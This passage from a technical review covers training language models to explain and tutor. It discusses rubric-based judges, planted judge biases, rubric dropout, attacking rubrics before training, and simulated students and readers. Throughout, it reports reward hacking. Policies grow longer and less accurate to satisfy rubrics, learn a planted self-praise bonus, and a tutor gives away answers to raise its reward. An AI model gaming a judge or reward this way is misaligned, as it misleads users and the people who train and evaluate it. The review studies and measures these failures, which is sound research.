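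- Reading in what isn't there (35%): the judge credits a claim that the answer only implies. An expert might infer the dilution from a remark about blood tests, but a patient wouldn't.
- Loose matching (29%): the judge accepts an answer on roughly the right topic, such as one that says blood changes during pregnancy.

Judges also gave credit for a recommendation alone when the criterion required the reason too. A policy trained on such marks could learn to write explanations like the pension advice that told people to file at 70 without saying why. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was nearly the same for both, so better judges may still make these mistakes, but less often.

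Medical and science experts checked one part of this study, the models' marking, by marking about 3,200 criteria in each field themselves. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the held-out panel's judges scored 79 to 81, the stronger training judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The stronger judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. But the experts marked answers by older models, not answers that a policy had written to earn the reward.

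### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that marks every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer, as the urine example showed. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the held-out judges compare the medical policy from the stronger judge's run with the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

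| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence that the rubrics' imbalance contributed is only correlational,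 because the researchers didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric.

The judges' instructions also partly explain why they preferred the untrained model. The researchers told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some readers might value the extra detail enough to accept the length, but the researchers didn't ask any readers. The fall in factual correctness is a problem whatever readers prefer.

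### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who divided a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, avoided this problem by adding a bias they chose themselves. In their experimental set-up, CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, so the researchers can track the two parts of the reward separately. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering the health questions in HealthBench.

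They counted hacking as started once the bonus was clearly raising the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. This never happened in two of the eight runs. The table shows the other six.

| Task | What the planted bias rewards | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
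| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Polite or reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio describes whether good answers had the feature more often than poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) / (odds of the feature in poor answers)

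If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor answers.

On each task, the policy found the biases with higher ratios first, probably because training rewards whole answers rather than separate features. When a good answer happens to contain a polite phrase, the update makes the phrase more likely along with the rest of the answer, so the policy earns the bonus more and more often. If a feature appears mostly in poor answers, the ordinary judge keeps giving those answers low scores, and the policy needs many more samples before the bonus outweighs the low scores.

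Six runs are not much evidence. If the order on each task were random, both orders would match the prediction one time in 36. A feature's frequency must matter too, since the researchers suspect that the two undiscovered features were too rare. This fits Egashira and colleagues' experiments with faulty arithmetic checkers, where triggers that went with bad answers tended to disappear if they were rare at the start. A policy trained on explanations would probably find a judge's preference for headings or extra examples early, because good explanations often have them.

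Once hacking started, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded the three-part format. The untrained model could produce that format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Of the planted biases, self-praise took the model the longest to find and did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. A 400-step trial would have ended before the hacking began, so a short trial can't show that a judge is safe to use.

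The human check in this study measured how strongly the planted feature showed in each answer, not the answer's quality. Five authors labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. Pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing the weak judge with the stronger one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale. In the science runs, the drop shrank from 1.65 to 0.31. This is the largest benefit that researchers have measured for any remedy without using the rubric, but a better judge can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

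Stopping before the decline also limits the damage, but developers need something other than the training reward to tell them when it starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated

gap = (average log probability per token without the rubric) − (average log probability per token with it)

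If the policy gives a typical token in these answers a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or −0.22. This gap, which is computed without a judge, approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping when the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These differences are small because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak.

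A more basic limitation is that the method can't detect harm the rubric doesn't mention, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues had an AI agent read the training logs. The agent compared answers from early and late in training, looked for features that had spread among high-scoring answers, and searched for the step at which the spread began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each sampled step in isolation, missed three of the six. Each run contained a single planted bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

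### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. The method is meant to reduce how much a policy gains from a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion is often missing.

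Suppose one answer leads its batch by 6 points because of one criterion with a weight of 6, and another leads by 6 points because of six criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 3 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so training gets a steadier signal from the answer that does better on many criteria. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Random removal would probably slow reward hacking without stopping it, because an answer that was ahead is still ahead on average.

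The results fit that expectation. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the held-out judge. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest policy (eight billion parameters) on questions from outside the training collection.

| | Best score, all criteria | Late average, all criteria | Best score, about half removed | Late average, about half removed |
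|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria raised the late average score (steps 400 to 600) by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Stopping at the right moment would have helped more, since the best science score with all the criteria was about ten points higher than the late average with half of them removed. The two remedies work together because a slower decline makes the exact stopping point matter less.

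Removing between 30% and 50% of the criteria generally worked best, though removing 50% brought no gain in medicine for the smallest policy. The one medical run with 60% removed scored half a point lower than with no removal, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Another method, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the answers in a batch, also did worse than using the unchanged rubric.

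Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed them together, which further improved the held-out judge's scores in both fields and for all three policy sizes. Model judges supplied all the scores, and each condition had one run. Since the held-out judge marked answers against rubrics, the study can't show whether removing criteria helps with faults that rubrics omit.

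### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training a policy against it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked 11 language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that nobody can work out the figure. One model's rubric gave full marks on a key criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. Under that rubric, an answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

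In the full test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 checked whether the exploiting answer went beyond the evidence. A rubric failed if an answer that went beyond the evidence scored at least as high as the honest one. On 150 questions, the failure rate ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling the models that wrote the rubrics to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rate for one of them from 67% to 49%. Two others also improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

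Rubrics based on lists of claims the evidence does and doesn't permit never failed on the 45 difficult questions. This result is partly circular, because the checking model used the same lists to decide which answers were dishonest.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues kept the same rubrics, answers and marks and changed only the checker, and the failure rate rose from 33% to 76% with one alternative and to 67% with another. A comparison with human verdicts found agreement on 38 of 40 cases, which is reassuring about clear-cut cases, but the sample is too small to settle which checker was right. The test also involved no training. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy normally sees only the question and must learn by trial and error what the judge will accept. The failure rates therefore show that high-scoring dishonest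 answers exist, but they don't show how often training would find them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, used this kind of attack to repair rubrics. In each round, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. The same model then acts separately as a quality judge and, if it confirms the flaw, revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

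The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

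They then trained three small policies on rubrics from five methods, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. The advantage after adjusting for length suggests that the policy wasn't just writing longer answers, but it is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

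Every step of the repair relies on models, so the rubric won't cover a flaw that the quality judge misses. The judge can probably detect a factual error, such as placing Paris in Asia. But if an explanation is accurate and complete yet impossible for a beginner to follow, a model that already has the background knowledge may miss the problem. Testing the explanation with readers would be the surest way to confirm that kind of flaw.

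## Simulated human readers: how closely they match people and how they serve in training

Human readers can show that an accurate explanation is too hard for a beginner, but they are too slow to score every explanation a model writes during training. If a simulated reader's answers were realistic enough, developers could run a comprehension test on each one within seconds and use the score as the reward.

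The main obstacle is language models' prior knowledge. In building a simulated reader for science news, Soós and colleagues found that a model answering their questions in the ordinary way was right 91.6% of the time, while the students they wanted it to imitate were right 35.2% of the time. Telling the model to play particular kinds of student lowered its score only to 90.2%. Such a reader is useless for comparing explanations, because even the best explanation can't raise its score much.

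### Why role-play leaves the knowledge in place

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports the same problem for test questions. Questions that people found hard were often trivial for models, and asking the models to answer as weak students didn't reliably change this. Larger models were no better at predicting which questions people would find hard. Combining several models didn't help much, because their estimates agreed with one another far more than with people's results.

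*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this the competence paradox and proposes that developers specify exactly what a simulated learner knows. That works only if the model keeps to the specification. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated primary school pupils that teachers use for practice, each with a written profile of its knowledge and misconceptions. They examined 130 conversations in which people had found at least one departure from the profile. More than half of the departures in the subtraction and science lessons, and 36.5% in an addition lesson, showed knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had.

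Xu and colleagues then took teachers' remarks that had triggered such a leak and presented them again. GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original subtraction and science conversations, broke the subtraction profile 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the conversation. Testing with isolated questions can therefore make a simulated learner look more realistic than it is. More capable models generally leaked less, but the comparison is biased against GPT-5.3-chat because the researchers chose cases it had already failed. Making GPT-5.5 reason more before answering slightly increased its leaks in conversations.

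### Measuring what science news teaches

To build a more realistic reader, Soós and colleagues first needed to know how people answer questions. They chose 30 research topics and had a model write six questions about each from the abstract of a scientific paper, then checked the questions by hand. Two questions per topic were true-or-false, two were multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two required an inference. Every question offered the option "I do not know", which counted as wrong but let the researchers separate ignorance from mistaken beliefs.

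Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered the questions before and after reading. Each student read news articles on ten topics, abstracts on another ten, and social media posts on the rest. Three groups rotated through the formats, so every topic appeared in every format.

| Format | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 21.7 | 80.3 | 58.6 | 168 seconds |
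| Abstract | 21.2 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 92 seconds |
| Social media post | 21.8 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 36 seconds |

Readers learned significantly more from articles and abstracts than from posts, and the difference between articles and abstracts was not significant. This is an easy test for the measure, because a short post leaves out many of the answers. Explanations that a policy writes for the same question usually differ much less. The gain also doesn't account for reading time, so rewarding a policy for the gain alone would not encourage brevity. Per minute of reading, readers gained about 44 points from posts, 35 from abstracts and 21 from articles.

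### Building a reader that forgets

The simulated reader runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and goes through the same steps as the students. Soós and colleagues added four components to make its answers more human.

- Reader types: the model plays one of five kinds of student, in proportions based on the real students' answers. About 27% are "heavy abstainers", who give up unless the answer is obvious, and 13% are "overconfident misreaders".
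- A short memory: the model writes down what such a reader might remember and answers from those notes, without the article.
- An "I do not know" option.
- Stated probabilities: the model gives a probability for each answer, and the program draws one at random. An answer with a probability of 0.6 comes up 60% of the time.

The table shows the effect of adding them one after another. The last column gives the correlation between simulated and human gains.

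| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Correlation with human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | −0.06 |
| With reader types | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | −0.04 |
| With short memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 0.07 |
| With "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.27 |
| With stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.26 |

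Letting the model admit ignorance helped most. Stated probabilities then brought the totals close to the students', but the correlation with human gain didn't rise. The correlation matters more for a reward. A program that ignored the article and gave right answers, wrong answers and "I do not know" at random, in the students' proportions, would match the totals but give a policy no information about which article was better.

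The totals also match partly because the researchers tuned the simulator to fit the same students' answers. The students' 35.2% is hard to reconcile with their scores in the reading study, which average about 45% over the two rounds of questions. Even after tuning, the simulator had more prior knowledge than the students, and it selected "I do not know" too often after reading social media posts. Its answers were closer to the students' for articles and abstracts.

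### Filtering training data with the simulator

Soós and colleagues then used the simulator to choose training examples. A language model wrote several news articles about each abstract, and the researchers kept those with a simulated gain above zero and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate them. On 300 new abstracts, simulated readers gained 0.168 from its articles, compared with 0.149 from those of a model trained without the filter. Because the researchers used the simulator both to select the training articles and to score the results, this comparison can't show whether people would benefit.

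The researchers recruited paid participants online and collected 640 readings on 20 topics. They compared the filtered model with their strongest alternative, an untuned Qwen3-4B that drafted each article and then revised it.

| | Draft and revise | Filtered training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | |
| Score after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | .695 |
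| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | .048 |

The evidence for an improvement is modest. The raw gain hardly changed, and the difference in normalized gain (the share of the possible improvement achieved) was only just significant, although a second statistical model gave a p-value of .015. That difference also shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04 if normalized gain is calculated from the average scores in the table, which gives 0.75 and 0.79.

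It's also unclear whether the filter caused the improvement. The model trained on filtered examples had seen news articles in training and the model it was compared with hadn't, so the training alone might have made the difference. It would have been fairer to have people also read articles from the model trained on unfiltered examples, but only simulated readers assessed that model.

Some of the improvement may come from supplying the answers to likely questions. One true-or-false question was whether volcanic rocks between basalt and rhyolite in composition were common at Yellowstone during a certain period. The filtered model's article mentioned that these rocks were missing, while the competitor's article discussed basalt and rhyolite without mentioning the gap. That is useful information, but the same question generator produced the questions for both the filter and the human test, and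 none of them required readers to apply what they had learned to a new case.

The simulator correctly predicted which model's articles would teach people more on average, but simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated across individual topics. Soós and colleagues therefore describe the simulator as a tool for developing models, not a replacement for testing people.

Other automatic measures were no more convincing. Across 40 articles, the rank correlation with human normalized gain was 0.30 for a count of word pairs shared with the abstract and 0.23 for BERTScore, which compares meanings. A model judge's ratings had correlations of 0.29 for accuracy, 0.17 for how much readers would learn, 0.09 for clarity and −0.02 for completeness. With so few articles, every confidence interval included zero. The interval for clarity ran from −0.22 to 0.39, which rules out a close link with learning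 but not a moderate one.

### Why filtering is a gentle test

Filtering puts much less pressure on a measure than reinforcement learning does. Keeping half of a set of texts shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100. The filtered texts also come from a model that was never trained on the simulator's scores. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from texts that already score well, so the policy can gradually learn to exploit errors in the measure that ordinary articles rarely trigger.

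The instructions for the reader types suggest where such errors might lie, because they tell the model to forget exact numbers and qualifiers such as "may" or "suggests". If simulated readers forget qualifiers anyway, a policy loses little by leaving them out, and the readers might remember bolder claims more easily. Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for gain could sacrifice nuance and scientific caution, and that training directly on the simulated gain could teach a policy to exploit the simulator or the generated questions. They left such training to future work.

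### Readers that improve whatever they are told

A simulated reader must also improve for the right reason. Suppose a simulated pupil works out 182 − 125 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 63 instead of 57. An explanation of borrowing should help this pupil more than advice about some other mistake or a bare "try again".

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven language models with these three kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. They told each model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then measured how often it switched to the correct one. Their score is

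selectivity = T − ½(M + G)

where T is the rate of correction after feedback on the actual misconception, M the rate after feedback on a different one, and G the rate after a general remark that the answer is wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had rates of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73, for a selectivity of 0.10. Qwen3-4B corrected itself more than 90% of the time in all three conditions, and its selectivity was 0.01. The models were apparently solving the problem again from their own knowledge.

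This behaviour would give almost no guidance as a reward. If training compared relevant and irrelevant feedback using Llama's rates, both would succeed or both would fail in 82% of comparisons. Only the relevant feedback would succeed in 10%, and only the irrelevant feedback in 8%.

The test may be somewhat harsh, because the models saw only the wrong answer and had to infer the misconception behind it, and because real pupils sometimes correct a slip when a teacher just says "try again". Do and colleagues raised selectivity by up to 0.56 through training, mostly by having models imitate invented examples of ideal behaviour. This shows that models can learn to respond selectively, but not that they then respond as real pupils do.

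### Simulators trained on real people

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on real people's records instead of relying on prompts. They first trained Qwen3-4B on pooled records from 100 or 200 people in a subject, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

The simulators were tested on two abilities, fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how closely a simulator's response matches what the person it simulates did. In chess, it is the share of moves predicted correctly. In writing, it is how similar the simulator's errors are to the person's in rate and type. In mathematics, it is the share of questions on which the simulator picks the student's answer from four options. Responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct response after reading a tutor's guidance about a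 mistake.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| Writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

GPT-5.4, a much larger model, received a description of each person in its prompt. StudentSim's advantage in fidelity is large only in chess, where it also beat Maia2 (0.454), a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating. In mathematics, the students had answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so a program that always chose the right answer would have had a fidelity of about 0.71, higher than either model. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well the simulators reproduce mistakes.

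A more basic limitation of responsiveness is that it compares the simulator's response with the correct one rather than with what the person did after receiving help. In chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance, and the people in the records never saw it. Every training example with guidance ended in the correct response, so the simulators learned that guidance leads to success. Responsiveness corresponds to T in the selectivity formula, but it lacks the two comparisons that would detect a reader who improves no matter what the tutor writes.

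The content of the guidance made some difference. In chess, StudentSim found the right move 99.6% of the time when the tutor diagnosed the error and stated the correction, and 76.5% when it only asked leading questions. Yang, Wang and colleagues defend their choice of target by pointing out that a tutor's reward should depend on whether its guidance leads to the right response, and that collecting real people's reactions to every piece of guidance would be very expensive. But a simulator used to train explanations also needs to fail when a real reader would.

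### A chess tutor trained on simulated pupils

*StudentSim* also includes a reinforcement learning experiment with a simulated pupil. The policy was a chess tutor with eight billion parameters, which saw a position and a player's wrong move and wrote guidance. The simulator, in the version trained on pooled records, read the guidance and chose a new move. Stockfish, a chess program, then measured how much better the new move was. The basic reward was

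tanh(improvement / 500)

with the improvement in hundredths of a pawn, limited to 1,500 in either direction. A move that was better by three pawns earned about 0.54. For comparison, the researchers trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the pupil, since earlier projects had often used an ordinary prompted model in that role.

Eight competitive chess players judged the guidance on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written it, producing 74 sets of ratings. Accuracy is the share of responses without a seriously misleading error, and the other ratings run from 1 to 5.

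| Tutor | Accuracy | Guidance | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as pupil, with two added checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The lower accuracy with GPT-5.4 is a difference of three responses out of 74, which could easily be chance. But training did not visibly improve accuracy, and the reward did little to encourage it. A tutor that names the best move but gives a false reason can receive as much reward as one that gives the true reason, if the pupil plays the move. In the responsiveness tests, GPT-5.4 followed the guidance 96.5% of the time when it directly stated the correction.

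The two added checks probably explain much of StudentSim's advantage. One lowered the reward for guidance that misdescribed the board, for example by placing a piece on the wrong square. The other favoured Socratic guidance, which leads the pupil with questions, by multiplying the reward by exp(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the text was Socratic. The factor is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.2, so the same improvement in the pupil's move received about four times the reward at the higher probability.

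These checks target nearly the same things as two of the three ratings. The first concerns factual errors about the board, and the raters judged personalization for a student who preferred Socratic teaching. Nobody trained a tutor with StudentSim alone, or with GPT-5.4 plus the checks, so the experiment can't separate the simulator's contribution from that of the checks. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that the checks couldn't be used with GPT-5.4 because they read a model's internal states, which OpenAI doesn't make available. But the checks assess the tutor's text, not the pupil's move, so the researchers could have run them on their own open model and multiplied the result by GPT-5.4's reward.

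This problem affects the guidance rating least. On that rating, the advantage over GPT-5.4 was 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and fewer factual errors could explain part of it. The raters were experts judging how well the guidance taught, and no student received the guidance and then took a test. The trial is therefore good evidence that a reward with suitable checks can improve experts' opinion of a tutor, but not that the tutor's students learn more.

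### Weak models as stand-ins for uninformed people

Using a weaker model as the reader might avoid excess knowledge, but a commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a forum post about making AI models communicate more clearly, objects that having Claude Fable explain things to the weaker Claude Haiku would be a poor substitute for explaining them to people. In the commenter's view, a weak model misunderstands in different ways from a person who merely lacks context.

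The kidney explanation shows how that could happen. Even a small model has probably been trained on many texts that say kidneys filter blood, so it could follow the explanation without a definition that a beginner needs. But it might fail to work out what happens to the protein in a patient's urine once a treatment repairs the kidneys, which an intelligent beginner could easily do. Training with this model as the reader would teach a policy to leave out definitions and spell out obvious inferences.

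Studies of students' mistakes give the objection some support. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict what real students would write next in online mathematics tutoring. When the real student made an error, prompted models made the same one only 1% to 3% of the time, and small models trained on student dialogues did so 5% to 8% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret without a human comparison, since another real student might not make the same error either. Further training on an average of seven realism scores improved most of the scores but made the models less likely to reproduce students' errors, with the smaller model's rate falling from 8.2% to 5.8%. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that training on such scores can lead to reward hacking.

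Models seem to match people more closely on multiple-choice tests. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 exam questions that had three wrong options each. When models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered wrongly, they picked the students' most common wrong answer about half the time or slightly more, compared with a third for random guessing. This rate may be fairly realistic, because students don't all make the same mistake. For example, if 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, 46% of those who answer wrongly choose the most common one.

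However, the probabilities the models gave to the wrong options correlated at only 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose them. Exam writers design wrong options to attract people with common misconceptions, which may make models' mistakes look more human than they would in open-ended answers. The study also didn't test how models or students respond to an explanation.

A simulated reader used for training should benefit from the same explanations as people, though it doesn't need to make exactly the same mistakes. Hong and Roth's experiment suggests that weak models may not meet this requirement, because GPT-4's explanations helped the weaker of their two models most and people hardly at all. A policy rewarded for that model's success could have scored well without helping people much.

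## Training experiments that reward another model's success

Training can reward an explanation for how well a second model performs a task after reading it, which is simpler than simulating a human reader. The second model must have enough room to improve that a better explanation can help it, but it doesn't have to resemble a person. A program can often mark the model's answers, which makes the reward easy to compute, but showing that the explanations also help people requires separate evidence.

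Researchers have trained tutors, teachers and provers by rewarding them for a second model's success. A tutor talks the second model through a problem, a teacher writes explanations for it to learn from, and a prover writes solutions for it to check. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics.

### A tutor that gains by giving away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor now known as TutorRL. Both the tutor and its student were small language models. The researchers chose mathematics problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help, so its mistakes were real ones and not an act. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student tried the same problem again several times, with the whole dialogue still in view. The reward was

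R = (share of correct answers) − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

A model judge read each dialogue and rejected it if the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the tutor's best strategy is to state the answer, because the student can copy it from the dialogue. Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time when told the answer and 50% of the time after patient questioning. With a penalty of λ for telling, the tutor's average reward is 0.9 − λ for telling and 0.5 for questioning, so telling is the better strategy whenever λ is below 0.4. The table shows results for several values of λ on 500 new problems. A different model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution.

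| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The student model did best with the tutor that nearly always told it the answer. When the penalty for revealing answers was low, tutors also did all the work themselves and left the student a final sum such as 2 + 3. Higher penalties suppressed this, but the student solved fewer problems, and we can't tell from the reward how much of that drop came from less copying and how much from less useful help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a true measure of learning would test transfer after a delay. They did not test the tutor with real students.

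### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which shares two authors with TutorRL, describes EDUARDO, a later training method (October 2026) that changes the test instead of adjusting the penalty. The title refers to a teacher's choice between helping too little, which leaves the student stuck, and helping too much, which leaves the student nothing to do. EDUARDO differs from TutorRL in three ways.

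- The student takes a near-transfer test, meaning a new problem that needs the same method as the one in the dialogue.
- Before the test, a program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own half of the dialogue.
- The dialogue must pass two gates. A model judge checks that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. Unlike the rubric scores in the earlier training experiments, a gate gives no partial credit.

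Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems by changing the numbers or the story of existing ones. The researchers kept a problem only if the same model, solving it afresh, arrived at the answer it had originally given. The student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, attempts each new problem 16 times without any dialogue and 16 times after one. The gain, Δ, is the normalized gain if its success rate rises and the plain difference if it doesn't. The reward is

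R = Δ × e if the dialogue passes both gates and Δ is positive

R = Δ if the dialogue passes both gates and Δ is zero or negative

R = −0.2 if the dialogue fails either gate

The factor e is 1 for a concise tutor and falls if the tutor's turns exceed 150 tokens of visible text or 512 tokens of private reasoning.

In one problem pair, for example, the tutored problem is to find m² − 2m + 1 when m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The answer is 8. The test problem is to find r² − 5r + 10 when r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The answer is 14, and the student found it in 6 of 16 attempts before any tutoring.

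Imagine that the student starts with the quadratic formula and gets lost in the square roots. The tutor asks which part of the expression also appears in the equation. The student writes that both contain m² − 2m, that the equation makes this equal to 7, and that the answer is therefore 7 + 1 = 8. The program hides the tutor's question, but the student's sentence remains, and it contains the method that the test problem needs. If the student now succeeds in 11 of 16 attempts, the gain is

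Δ = (0.6875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.5

and a concise tutor receives a reward of 0.5. If every tutor turn had run to 300 visible tokens, e would be 0.5 and the reward 0.25. If the dialogue had confused the student, so that it succeeded in only 4 attempts, the reward would be −0.125.

The tutor could instead simply state that m² − 2m is 7 and the answer is 8. If the student replies "Thanks", nothing useful remains after the hiding, and the gain is probably close to zero. But if the student repeats the explanation, that copy remains and may help with the test problem as much as a sentence the student had worked out for itself. Only the gate against handing over the solution then separates this dialogue from one where the student did the work, by reducing the copied dialogue's reward from 0.5 to −0.2.

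### Why a better test was not enough

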